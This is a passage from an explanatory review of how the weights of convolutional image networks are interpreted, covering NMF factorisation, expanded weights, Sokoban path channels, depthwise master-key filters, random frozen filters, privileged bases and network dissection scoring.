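With three factors, S is 25 by 3 and C is 3 by 128, so 459 numbers replace 3,200. Each row of C gives the amount of each input channel in one factor. The matching column of S, arranged as a 5 by 5 grid, shows where that factor raises or lowers the output. To study several filters with the same factors, we stack their rows in M.

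The algorithm starts with random numbers, then alternates between improving S with C fixed and improving C with S fixed until the error stops falling. In the one-sided version that Voss and colleagues recommend, only S may contain negative numbers. One way to do this is to put the positive weights and the sizes of the negative weights in separate blocks of rows, factorise both blocks with the same C, and subtract the second block's map from the first block's map.

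The rule about signs affects the answer, as an invented filter with two positions and four input channels shows:

| Position | Grass texture | Wire mesh | Clear sky | Blurred wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Right | −4 | −2 | 3 | 3 |

Without restrictions, a single factor (4, 2, −3, −3) with the map (1, −1) reproduces this table exactly. Since NMF can't put negative numbers in a factor, it returns two factors, (4, 2, 0, 0) with the map (1, −1) and (0, 0, 3, 3) with the map (−1, 1). These are easier to name because each adds up similar channels instead of subtracting unlike ones. But the split is partly a product of the method, so we need other evidence that both factors are meaningful.

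The quickest way to use NMF is to compute three factors and display them as red, green and blue. The picture shows the spatial structure of many filters at a glance, though not what the factors stand for. With such pictures, Voss and colleagues found horizontal bands in the weights of the last few convolutional layers of some networks, those that average each channel over all positions after the last convolution.

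The most thoroughly worked example is a family of fifteen channels in mixed3a. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) found that each channel responds where fine detail (high spatial frequency) on one side meets smooth texture (low spatial frequency) on the other. In photographs, this often happens where something sharp, such as a hummingbird's tiny head feathers, stands in front of a blurred background. Using synthetic images with two frequencies side by side, they confirmed that each channel prefers a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen cover the full circle.

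Most of the slices from conv2d2 to channel 110 of this family are either positive on the left and negative on the right, or the reverse. The strongest slices of the other detectors also fall into two groups, rotated to match each detector's orientation, and each group has the same input channels throughout the family. Two-factor NMF recovers the groups, and feature visualisation of the factors gives a generic fine texture for one and a smooth one for the other.

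Schubert and colleagues then tested the factors on synthetic images with just one frequency region. The responses depended little on the pattern's orientation. The first factor responded to high frequencies and the second to low ones, which is independent evidence for the factorisation. Neither factor is close to a single channel. The five largest channel contributions to the high-frequency factor range from 0.55 to 0.93, and the largest is only about 27% of the sum of the five.

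Channel 181 of conv2d2 shows why labels and weights have to be checked against each other. It looks like a detector of texture contrasts, which has its own spatial layout. If a high-low detector used that layout, its slice from channel 181 should have a positive stripe down the middle. The slice instead resembles those from the high-frequency group, so the detector seems to use channel 181 simply as a sign of fine detail.

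The architecture could also have produced such neat factors, since the connection from conv2d2 to mixed3a runs through a narrow layer that resembles a factorisation. Schubert and colleagues raise this possibility, but they recovered similar factors in three other networks, including ones without such a layer.

NMF has drawbacks that aren't visible in the neat case. A factor can itself be polysemantic. Factors also don't line up with the ReLU, which acts on channels, so a factor's total doesn't show which of its channels were active. And if every filter gets its own factors, it is hard to combine the readings into an account of the whole network.

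### Multiplying weights across layers

Many convolutions in InceptionV1 come in pairs. A 1 by 1 convolution first reduces the number of channels, and a 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 convolution then works on this *bottleneck*, which saves computation. Because a bottleneck has to carry so much information, its channels are often polysemantic, and slices that start from them are hard to label. *Expanded weights* skip the bottleneck by connecting the wider layer before it to the layer after it:

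E_oi(x, y) = Σ_b V_ob(x, y) · U_bi

Here U_bi is the weight from input channel i to bottleneck channel b, and V_ob is the slice from b to output channel o. The result looks like an ordinary slice from i to o. The formula leaves out the ReLU between the two convolutions. In practice, Voss and colleagues replace the non-linear steps with linear ones and compute the gradient of the output with respect to the input channel. The arc of the curve detector and the slices of the high-low frequency detectors above are both expanded weights of this kind.

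The same multiplication can cover several full layers, and this sometimes reveals a simpler structure. For example, channel 208 of mixed3b gets its strongest inputs from channels that contrast black and white with colour. The slices connecting it to those channels are hard to interpret individually, but expanding them one layer further back shows that together they test for the absence of colour in the centre.

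This works as long as the missing ReLU doesn't matter, but it matters a great deal for the boundary detectors in mixed3b. These channels respond to the edges of objects, partly based on input from high-low frequency detectors. Channel 345, which detects vertical boundaries, has positive weights from high-low detectors of both polarities, since an object can be sharp on either side of its edge.

A simplified example shows what happens to the expanded weights. Let l and r be the amounts of fine detail on the left and right. One high-low detector computes ReLU(l − r), another computes ReLU(r − l), and the boundary channel adds them.

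| Fine detail | ReLU(l − r) | ReLU(r − l) | Boundary channel | Expanded weights predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both sides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first detector contributes the weights (1, −1) and the second (−1, 1). Only fine detail influences the boundary channel in this example, but the weights sum to (0, 0), which suggests that fine detail has no influence. The same thing happens with the real weights. Channel 89 of conv2d2 strongly affects the high-low detectors that feed channel 345, but the expanded slice from 89 to 345 is nearly blank.

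When the red and green slices of a first-layer filter cancel on a grey edge, the filter outputs zero. But in an expanded slice, the ReLUs keep the two paths separate, so the cancellation exists only in the multiplied weights. A blank expanded slice is therefore weak evidence that two channels are unconnected. NMF has the same problem, because one factor of a boundary detector will contain high-low detectors of both polarities.

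One can find the hidden influence by keeping the ReLUs and computing the gradient for particular images. In the example, the gradient is (1, −1) when the left side is sharper and (−1, 1) when the right side is. Voss and colleagues suggest this method and two variants of it, searching for the largest gradient that any image produces and factorising the gradients of many images into typical cases.

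### The weights nobody looks at

All of these readings focus on the larger weights. Voss and colleagues admit that this leaves a long tail of small weights, which at some point become impractical to examine. They don't know how much these weights matter, but suspect they may be important because of polysemantic channels. *Zoom In* also reports that the curve detectors have many smaller weights whose role its authors don't understand.

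Small weights can add up to a large part of a filter's output. Suppose one slice contributes 1 to the output and 100 others contribute 0.05 each. The 100 contributions typically add up to about 0.5 in either direction if their signs are random, but if they all have the same sign they add up to 5, far more than the slice chosen for display. The total depends on how the input channels vary together. Voss and colleagues hope that networks trained to have few non-zero weights would avoid this problem, but they call it speculative whether conclusions from such networks would carry over to ordinary ones.

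### A network that plans with its channels

One can disable whatever a reading leaves out to estimate how much it matters. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did this for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. The network is recurrent, so it keeps its channel values from one move to the next. It has three layers of 32 channels each and runs through them three times before each move.

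Each channel is a map of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 and labelled 75. They call 59 of them *path channels*, because a strong value at a square means a box or the player will leave that square in a certain direction. For example, the six "box right" channels mark the squares from which the network will later push a box to the right. Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so even here no single channel covers the whole concept.

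With labels this concrete, the 3 by 3 slices between channels can be interpreted. Slices between channels for the same direction pass the activation on to a neighbouring square, which extends a planned path forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Between channels for different directions, some weaker slices let a path turn, and others are negative at the same square, so competing directions suppress each other. These patterns are clearest in averages over many slices. In most individual slices, the expected pattern is shifted or has an extra square or two. The channels' activation maps are also often a square or two away from the true position on the board, so reading a slice as a movement requires knowing both channels' offsets.

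The network's first two convolutions have no non-linearity, such as a ReLU, between them. Taufeeque and colleagues could therefore multiply both convolutions' weights with the next layer's to get 9 by 9 slices that apply directly to the colour image, without the error that spoils the boundary detectors. These slices start paths next to the player, boxes and targets.

To test the labels, they erased the stored values of a group of channels before each step and let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 random path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. The 10.5% drop is also a rough indication of what an account based on path channels alone would miss.

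In a second test, they changed channel values according to the labels to make the player take a different move from the one the network had chosen. For comparison, the table includes linear probes, which are directions fitted to predict future moves.

| What was changed | Success in redirecting the move |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the player's square | 98.9% |
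| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The labelled channels did slightly better than the fitted directions for boxes and much better for the player. Taufeeque and colleagues explain this by saying that the probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The score for agent-movement channels is low because the test included all moves, while those channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

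They also tested some of the slices. On a level with two equally good paths, the network normally settles on one. When they set the slices between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both paths stayed active. Negative values appear at walls and then spread back along a failed path. In a second experiment, making these values positive protected the path in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones.

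A third result only partly supports the account. Multiplying the weights that update the stored channels by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, instead of 15 by 15. This fits the idea that paths fade as these slices extend them, but the account doesn't explain why multiplying only the slices of the path channels worked less well.

The main features reappeared in four more networks of the same design. Twenty-one channels remain unlabelled, and the rule by which the network switches between boxes is still unknown. Sokoban is also a very favourable case because it has a small board, four directions and concepts that fit a grid of squares. The result is strong evidence against the claim that hidden slices are unreadable in principle, but it gives little indication of how many are readable in a photograph classifier.

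### Filters that span channels

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, change the network instead, so that its weights have an exact decomposition. They replace each convolution and its ReLU with two convolutions whose outputs are multiplied. Let x be all the numbers under the window, and u and v the two filters, each written as one long list. The output is

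(u · x)(v · x) = Σ_j λ_j (f_j · x)²

Each f_j is an *eigenfilter* with the full shape of a filter, and λ_j determines whether a match with f_j raises or lowers the output. The smallest readable part is therefore a pattern across all input channels rather than a single slice.

For a single output channel, the sum has at most two terms. If u and v have the same length, it is

(u · x)(v · x) = ¼ ((u + v) · x)² − ¼ ((u − v) · x)²

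Oozeer and colleagues observed exactly two eigenvalues per channel and concluded that single channels are an uninformative basis. The identity holds for any weights, trained or random, so the count can't be evidence of what training did to a channel. But the identity does mean that decomposing one channel tells us little more than the two original filters do. A combination of several output channels can have more terms for the method to sort.

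To find a useful combination, they trained a probe to detect cheese at one position in the mazes their network solves. They then used *singular value decomposition*, which splits the probe's weights into pairs, each with a direction across channels and a map across positions. The first pair accounted for 30% of the variance, and the first 16 together accounted for 90%. For the first direction, the strongest positive eigenfilter responded most at the cheese but also responded to other patterns. The strongest negative eigenfilter reduced the response to those patterns and left the response to the cheese.

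Their ablations are preliminary. Keeping two eigenfilters per output channel restored the maze-solver's full performance, but each channel has only two, so this removed nothing. When the entire last convolutional layer was ablated, the network still solved mazes, but more slowly. The more striking result is that one eigenvector per action, out of many, was enough to solve nearly every maze, but this was in the final layer, which is fully connected and has no slices to read.

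## When spatial filtering and channel mixing are separate layers

A standard convolution compares neighbouring positions within each input channel (spatial filtering) and sums the results over all the channels (channel mixing). Since it uses the same weights for both, we can't easily tell whether spatial filtering or channel mixing makes one output channel a car detector and another a curve detector. Many newer networks use separate layers for the two operations. Researchers can then replace or freeze the weights in one type of layer and see how much accuracy the network loses.

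### One slice per filter

A *depthwise convolution* applies a separate k by k grid to each input channel and doesn't sum across channels. Each filter therefore has only one slice, and each output channel is a filtered version of a single input channel. A *pointwise convolution* mixes the channels. Its slices are 1 by 1, so it computes weighted sums of the channels at each position and ignores neighbouring positions. A depthwise layer followed by a pointwise one is a *depthwise-separable convolution*.

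A standard convolution with k by k grids, C input channels and C output channels has k²C² weights, while the separable version has k²C + C², as Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari explain in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025). With 7 by 7 grids and 96 channels, the standard convolution has 451,584 weights and the separable version has 13,920, of which only 4,704 are in the grids.

Most of the experiments below use ConvNeXt, a family of image classifiers from 2022, or its successor ConvNeXt V2. Each block has a depthwise layer with 7 by 7 grids, a pointwise layer that makes the block four times as wide, and another pointwise layer that narrows it again. Only the depthwise layer filters spatially. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has 18 blocks with a total of 6,624 depthwise filters, which contain about 325,000 weights. The pointwise layers in those blocks have about 25.9 million, so nearly 99% of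 the combined weights mix channels.

If nothing stands between the two layers, we can multiply them out into one standard convolution. Let D_i be the grid for input channel i, and P_oi the pointwise weight from channel i to output channel o. The slice from i to o is then

W_oi = P_oi · D_i

Suppose D_i is [−1, 0, 1] and the pointwise weights to three output channels are 2, −0.5 and 0. The three slices are then [−2, 0, 2], [0.5, 0, −0.5] and [0, 0, 0]. Every slice for input channel i is a multiple of D_i, so the output channels differ only in their pointwise weights. The grid could still depend on the input channel. Perhaps channels that respond to dogs have one kind of grid and channels that respond to wheels have another.

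### The same few shapes in every layer

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) visualized the depthwise grids of several compact networks in *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization*. Many resemble textbook image operators, with some detecting edges and others blurring. In the middle layers, many are close to the *identity*, with one large value in the centre and values near zero around it. An identity grid passes its input channel on unchanged. It is the easiest grid to read, but it doesn't show whether the channel marks fur or window frames.

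In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) used autoencoders, networks that compress their input to a short code and then rebuild it, to sort millions of trained depthwise filters from various models. In all layers, the filters fell into a few main clusters resembling differences of Gaussians and their first and second derivatives. A Gaussian is a smooth round bump that blurs an image. The difference of two Gaussians responds to spots, and a first derivative responds to edges. The clusters covered over 95% of the filters in ConvNeXt V2 models and over 90% in ConvNeXt models.

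Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues go further in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025). They propose that depthwise filters tend towards the same general-purpose sets whatever the dataset, task or architecture. To test this, they trained ConvNeXt Tiny on the man-made things in ImageNet and copied its depthwise filters into a new network. They kept these filters fixed and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet's natural classes. Accuracy was 86.9%, the same as for a network that learned its own filters. If the copied filters had been specialised for man-made things, accuracy should have been lower.

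Two variants of the experiment provide stronger evidence. When the researchers shuffled the filters at random across layers, accuracy was still 86.2%. When they used only the filters from the first three layers and repeated them through the rest of the network, it was again 86.9%. Shuffling breaks any link between a grid and the channel it came with, so the new network can't have relied on it.

Filters also transferred between very different kinds of images. A small ConvNeXt classifying cat and dog breeds reached 52.4% accuracy with frozen filters from a network trained on the same photographs. Its accuracy was 11.5 points higher with filters from a network trained on hand-drawn sketches, probably because that network was trained on more than ten times as many images.

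Babaiee and colleagues contrast their results with a 2014 experiment by Yosinski and colleagues, who copied whole standard layers between networks and lost more accuracy the deeper they went. The comparison is uneven because a copied standard layer includes its channel mixing, while in ConvNeXt the training could still change nearly all the weights. The age of the 2014 experiment also matters, since ResNet-50, a more recent network without depthwise layers, kept 92.5% of its original accuracy when all 49 of its convolutional layers came from a network trained on the man-made classes.

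### Eight filters in place of 6,624

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, looked for the smallest set of filters that would do. They trained an autoencoder to compress each 7 by 7 filter to a single number between 0 and 1, took 50 evenly spaced numbers and decoded them into 50 candidate filters. They then replaced each filter in a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with the closest match of the form

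a · f′ + b

Here f′ is one of the candidates, and a and b are numbers fitted to the original filter. The factor a adds no real freedom, because the pointwise layer can absorb it. The candidates were removed one at a time, starting with the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten were left and fell steeply below eight. A second search, around the ten best candidates, produced the final eight.

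With these eight filters and no retraining, the ImageNet accuracy of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny fell from 83.0% to 76.7%. HorNet Tiny, which has a substantially different architecture and was not used in the search, fell from 82.3% to 76.0%. Eight random filters gave 0.10% in ConvNeXt, the same as guessing among a thousand classes. A stronger control, ten evenly spaced candidates from the same autoencoder, gave only 1.0%, so accuracy depends on which natural-looking shapes are chosen.

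Lindeberg and colleagues replaced the eight filters with mathematical idealisations. Four compare a pixel with its neighbour above, below, left or right, after very slight blurring. Two are smoother edge detectors, one horizontal and one vertical. One sharpens the image, and one is a small Gaussian that blurs it. They tried six ways of setting the widths of the blurs, and the best matched the spatial spread of each idealised filter to that of the learned one.

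The table gives ImageNet accuracies for ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. The 76.7% and 0.10% figures come from the earlier search, and the rest come from the work on idealised filters.

| Depthwise filters | Other weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All learned | Trained together with the filters | 82.79% |
| Eight master key filters, frozen | Trained around the filters | 82.70% |
| Eight idealised filters, frozen | Trained around the filters | 82.55% |
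| Eight idealised filters, blur widths learned | Trained around the filters | 82.61% |
| Eight master key filters | Left as they were | 76.7% |
| Eight idealised filters | Left as they were | 65.70% |
| Eight random filters | Left as they were | 0.10% |

The first four figures are averages over three runs. The gap of 0.10 points between the learned filters and the frozen master keys is about as large as the variation between runs. The idealised filters lose 0.25 points, which is probably a real but small loss. The lower rows show that a finished network does depend on the details of its filters, presumably because training adjusted the pointwise weights to them.

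Lindeberg and colleagues chose which of the eight shapes each channel in these networks would get by matching the filters of a fully trained model, and they started the other weights from a pretrained network. The experiment therefore shows that eight shapes are enough if they are assigned to channels well. The shuffling experiment suggests that the assignment isn't critical, but that experiment used the full variety of learned filters.

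Zhang and colleagues had found something similar in a much smaller network. It reached 67.6% accuracy on ImageNet with all depthwise filters learned, 66.2% with six fixed edge detectors and two fixed Gaussians, and 64.4% with only four fixed edge detectors. Zhang and colleagues say it is still unclear how the network uses the edges.

### A readable grid on an unknown channel

In the assignment that Lindeberg and colleagues used, 4,176 of the 6,624 filters (63%) are the small Gaussian. As they first fitted it, this Gaussian puts about half its weight on the central pixel and most of the rest on the four adjacent pixels. Reading every grid in this network would therefore show that most channels are slightly blurred copies of their inputs. That describes the spatial operation correctly, but the description is the same for all 4,176 channels, so nearly everything that distinguishes them must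 come from their inputs, which earlier layers have mixed.

When training could change the blur's width, the learned widths averaged about 0.8 pixels across the 4,176 channels, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 pixels. That is much more variation than for most of the other shapes, but learning the widths raised accuracy by only 0.06 points.

If the mixing determines the feature, pointwise layers should transfer badly between datasets. Babaiee and colleagues tested this, but their test couldn't isolate the effect of changing datasets. On photographs of food, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 63.6% even when the frozen pointwise layers came from a network trained on the same photographs. They suspect the remaining weights are hard to train around frozen pointwise layers, and warn that such drops don't necessarily prove specialisation.

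One finding seems to suggest the opposite. *Network dissection* compares each channel's map with regions that people have labelled as objects, parts, textures and so on. *Depthwise Convolution is All You Need for Learning Multiple Visual Domains* (2019) applied it to three late layers of a ResNet-26 with separable convolutions. Channels after a depthwise convolution matched parts and objects, while channels after a pointwise convolution matched only textures.

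This doesn't contradict the other results, because network dissection scores output maps, not weights. A depthwise output channel responds to whatever its input channel already responds to. A grid that blurs scattered responses into a solid patch could also make the map overlap better with the outline of a dog, but it would do the same for a channel that responds to cars. These experiments didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the spatial step can make an object easier to see in a channel without determining which object it is.

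### Random spatial filters

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, removed the recognisable shapes altogether by freezing all the spatial filters of various networks at their random starting values and training everything else. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by only 1.6 to 1.9 points in ResNet-50, ResNet-101, a wide version of ResNet-50 and MobileNet v2, all of which have pointwise layers after their spatial ones. Networks without such layers lost at least 16 points. On ImageNet, networks with pointwise mixing lost 3.21 to 8.19 points, and ResNet-18, which lacks it, lost 35.34.

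Gavrikov and Keuper explain the difference with a lemma. A spatial layer followed directly by a pointwise layer is equivalent to a single spatial layer, whose filters are weighted sums of the original ones. To prove it, let S_ji be the slice from input channel i to intermediate channel j, and leave out the biases. The spatial layer computes

h_j = Σ_i (S_ji ⋆ x_i)

and the pointwise layer then computes

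y_o = Σ_j P_oj · h_j = Σ_j P_oj · Σ_i (S_ji ⋆ x_i)

The star only multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the products. We can therefore move the factor P_oj onto the weights and collect all the terms for the same input channel:

y_o = Σ_i (Σ_j P_oj · S_ji) ⋆ x_i

The bracket contains a single k by k grid, which is the slice of the combined filter from input i to output o.

The combined grid can detect something that none of the original grids detects. For example, a layer could apply [0, −1, 1] and [−1, 1, 0], one-dimensional versions of two of the eight idealised filters, to the same input channel.

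| Pointwise weights | Combined grid | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | [−0.5, 0, 0.5] | An edge |
| 1 and −1 | [1, −2, 1] | A thin line |

Both rows use the same two grids, and only the pointwise weights determine whether they form an edge detector or a line detector. Lindeberg and colleagues derive both combinations and note that a horizontal and a vertical edge detector, weighted by cos φ and sin φ, can form an edge detector for any orientation φ. But they caution that a depthwise layer applies its grids to different input channels, so this describes what the whole population of filters could do, not how any two of them combine.

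Filters can also be built from random grids, if there are enough of them. A 3 by 3 filter with 16 input channels has 144 weights, and 144 random filters of that size are practically certain to be linearly independent, so any filter of that size can be written as a weighted sum of them. With fewer random filters, weighted sums can produce only some filters.

Gavrikov and Keuper tested the lemma by inserting a pointwise layer directly after every spatial convolution of a small network, ResNet-20, and increasing the number of random filters available for mixing. With 128 times the usual number, the network with frozen filters reached 91.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 91.60% for an ordinary ResNet-20 that learned its filters. The difference is close to the variation over four runs (0.10 and 0.23 points), so it is better evidence that freezing the filters didn't hurt accuracy than that it helped.

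They repeated this on ImageNet with ResNet-18d, a variant of ResNet-18, using one run per setting.

| Version of ResNet-18d | Spatial filters learned | Spatial filters random and frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 72.60% | 37.85% |
| Pointwise layers added | 71.82% | 61.28% |
| Pointwise layers and 8 times the spatial filters | 71.88% | 71.30% |
| Pointwise layers and 64 times the spatial filters | 71.94% | 72.46% |

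The second row is the most informative. It has the same number of random filters as the first, but mixing them recovers more than 23 points. This comparison is cleaner than the one between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which also differ in depth and width. Gavrikov and Keuper found that increasing either alone narrows the gap.

The network still uses spatial patterns, but everything it has learned about them is in the pointwise weights, which combine the frozen random grids into filters that aren't noise. As the number of random filters grew, the combined filters in the first layer became less random and ended up slightly less varied than ordinary learned ones. Somebody who inspected only the k by k grids would see random numbers, even though the network classifies as well as a normal one.

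MobileNet v2's spatial layers are depthwise, so each sum in the lemma has only one term, P_oi · D_i, and every slice remains a scaled random filter. Even so, freezing them lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.9 points. One likely reason is that each block begins with a pointwise layer that increases the number of channels, so many depthwise channels receive overlapping mixtures of the same few inputs. The next pointwise layer can then combine several random filters applied to similar content.

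### Where the equivalence breaks down

Real networks usually have another operation between the two layers. In a trained network, batch normalisation only rescales and shifts each channel by fixed amounts, so one can absorb it into the pointwise weights and bias. ConvNeXt uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the average over all channels at each position and divides by their standard deviation there. The subtraction is linear, so the lemma still holds. The divisor varies with position and image but is the same for all channels, so it changes the strength of the combined filter but not its shape.

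A ReLU between the layers is a more serious obstacle, as it was for expanded weights, because no single filter then reproduces the result. This may partly explain why the off-the-shelf networks lost some accuracy with frozen filters, while the specially built ones lost none.

When Gavrikov and Keuper enlarged the grids in their ResNet-20 to 5 by 5, 7 by 7 and 9 by 9, the advantage of learned filters over random ones grew with the size. This is partly because larger filters have more weights and so need more combinations. Large learned filters also vary mostly near the centre and are almost constant further out, while random filters and their weighted sums vary equally everywhere. Mixing more random filters narrowed the gap, but the combined 9 by 9 filters never became as sharp as learned ones.

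ConvNeXt uses 7 by 7 filters, so results for random 3 by 3 filters may not carry over to it. Babaiee and colleagues got an accuracy of 0.10% with eight random filters, but they put those filters into a trained network without retraining the rest, so their result doesn't settle the question either.

### Dominant slices in standard filters

In a standard convolution, training can give every slice its own shape. It seems to use less of this freedom than one might expect. *Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions* (2020) examined filters from VGG-19, Inception v2 and ResNet-50 and found that the slices of one filter often look like copies of a common "blueprint", each with its own strength and sign. If that held exactly, with a shared grid B_o and one number w_oi per input channel, the filter would simplify to

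y_o = Σ_i (w_oi · B_o) ⋆ x_i = B_o ⋆ (Σ_i w_oi · x_i)

This reverses the order of the separable convolution by mixing the channels first and then filtering the mixture, so the slices for one output channel share a shape, rather than the slices for one input channel as in the depthwise case.

To measure how common this is, the paper applies principal component analysis to the slices of each filter. The first component is the grid pattern that accounts for the largest share of the variation among the slices. A blueprint would produce a high share, but so would one slice with much larger weights than the rest. Suppose the squared weights of one slice add up to 100 and those of 127 unrelated slices add up to 0.1 each. The first component will then closely match the large slice and account for nearly 90% of the variation, even though the slices share no blueprint.

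Some filters do seem to have dominant slices. In standard convolutions that shrink the image, Zhang and colleagues saw "one or more salient" slices per filter, which often resemble blur grids, and they noticed something similar in the last convolutional layers. They take this as a sign that many weights are redundant. They show pictures from a few networks, but don't report how many filters have such slices or what happens when the other slices are removed. A slice can also stand out merely because the values in its input channel are small, so it may contribute less than it appears to.

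Reading slices individually would work best for a filter with one dominant slice. The filter's output would be little more than a filtered version of one input channel, as in a depthwise layer. If the slice blurs, the output channel is a blurred copy of the input channel, and its meaning depends on what the input channel represents. With a shared blueprint, the grid B_o acts on a weighted combination of channels, so we would still have to interpret that combination even if we could describe the grid perfectly.

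## Whether output channels are special directions

A layer's output channels are only a few of its possible directions, and labelling them makes sense only if they are better than other directions in some way. The next layer's filters don't favour single channels over combinations, so if channels are special, it is probably because of the ReLU.

### Why a ReLU sets the channels apart

Suppose a layer has no ReLU and outputs a list z of C numbers at each position, one per channel. We could multiply this list by any invertible matrix M and multiply the next layer's weights by the inverse of M. The network would give the same answers, but each channel would be a weighted sum of the old ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) makes this argument about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. In the paper's terms, such a layer has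 no *privileged basis*, because nothing in the architecture distinguishes its axes from other directions.

With a ReLU in between, the trick works only if M can move through it:

ReLU(M z) = M ReLU(z) for every z

This holds for a permutation, which only reorders the channels, and for multiplying each channel by its own positive number. It fails for a rotation unless the rotation only reorders the channels. For example, a 45-degree anticlockwise rotation sends (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), so it turns two channels with the values (1, −1) into (√2, 0).

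| Order of the steps | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, then ReLU | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| ReLU, then rotation | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |

The two results differ in direction and length. The channels of a layer with a ReLU therefore form a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues say this may encourage features to line up with the channels but doesn't guarantee it. They consider a privileged basis the minimum condition for asking whether a channel is interpretable.

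Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, moved the axes of a non-linearity to test whether it causes activations to align with them. He trained small autoencoders on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (photographs). In one autoencoder, the compressed code had 24 channels, and the non-linearity, an S-shaped function called tanh, acted along 48 chosen directions instead of along the channels. There was no non-linearity just before the code, so any alignment had to come from the learned weights in earlier layers, not from tanh acting directly on the activations.

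To find the alignment, Bird rotated a cone through every plane spanned by two of the chosen directions and measured the share of activation vectors inside it. The cone extended about 26 degrees from its centre. Before training, the share stayed low at every angle, but after training it peaked whenever the cone passed a chosen direction. The activations did not cluster around the ordinary channel axes.

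This is good evidence that a non-linearity can cause alignment, though only in small autoencoders without ReLUs. The alignment was uneven: some planes contained up to about 90% of the data and many contained almost none. Bird left out normalisation and chose an optimiser and starting weights that favour no axes, because any of the three might otherwise privilege certain directions. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) adds the connections between neurons as another possible influence. Activations that cluster along an axis also need not correspond to anything people have a name for.

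### Random directions with sensible top images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made the best-known argument against privileged channels. They claimed that there is "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of them. For a network trained on MNIST and for AlexNet, they took images not used in training and picked out those with the strongest responses, first for single units and then for random directions in the same layer. In both networks, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a unit. They concluded that the meaning is in the space as a whole and not in the individual units.

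They judged the images by eye and gave no score. They also acknowledged that such an analysis doesn't explain how a unit behaves on the rest of its inputs. This is a serious limitation because images of the same kind tend to have similar activations, so the images furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another.

The invented code from the first section shows how this happens. A dog gives (1, 1, 0), a car (0, 1, 1) and a cat (1, 0, 1). The arbitrary weights 0.8, −0.1 and 0.6 give 0.7 for a dog, 0.5 for a car and 1.4 for a cat. All the top images are cats, so the direction looks like a cat detector, although it responds half as strongly to dogs. Channel 1 looks worse on this test because its top images are a mix of dogs and cats. Similar top images are therefore weak evidence that a direction is meaningful, whether it is a channel or a random direction.

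### How network dissection scores a channel

A better comparison needs a score that counts misses and false alarms over many images. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built such a score by measuring how well each channel outlines every concept in a labelled collection of images.

The collection, Broden, combines several existing datasets and has labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Texture and scene labels apply to whole images.

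The procedure for one channel has four steps:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the channel's value at every position.
2. Find the level that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all these positions.
3. Enlarge each of the channel's maps to the size of the labelled image, and mark the regions above that level.
4. For each concept, compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that is both marked and labelled, divided by the area that is marked or labelled or both. The areas are totals over many images, not averages of separate scores.

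Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector for the concept with which it has the highest IoU, provided that IoU is above 0.04. To summarise a layer, they count the different concepts that have at least one detector and call this the number of *unique detectors*, so ten channels that detect lamps add only one to the number.

IoU combines completeness and exclusivity in one number, because missed lamps and marked non-lamps both lower it. But a channel can score 0.04 with little of either. Suppose a channel marks 0.5% of the scored area and lamps also cover 0.5%. If the overlap is 0.0385% of the area, the union is 0.9615% and the IoU is 0.04. Only about 8% of the marked area is on lamps, and the channel misses about 92% of the lamp area. The overlap is still about 15 times what chance would produce, so the channel carries information about lamps, but that isn't enough to call it a lamp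 detector.

The fixed 0.5% level also caps the score for large concepts. If a concept covers more than 12.5% of the scored area, a channel that marks 0.5% can't reach an IoU of 0.04, even if every marked pixel is correct. A channel that responded perfectly to sky could therefore fail.

Bau and colleagues also compared their labels with people's judgements for AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of photographs of scenes. Annotators wrote short descriptions of each channel, and online raters then judged whether these fitted the image patches to which the channel responded most strongly. The raters agreed with the description for 194 of the 256 channels in conv5, the last convolutional layer. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) reported in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the work, that 114 of the 194 were object channels.

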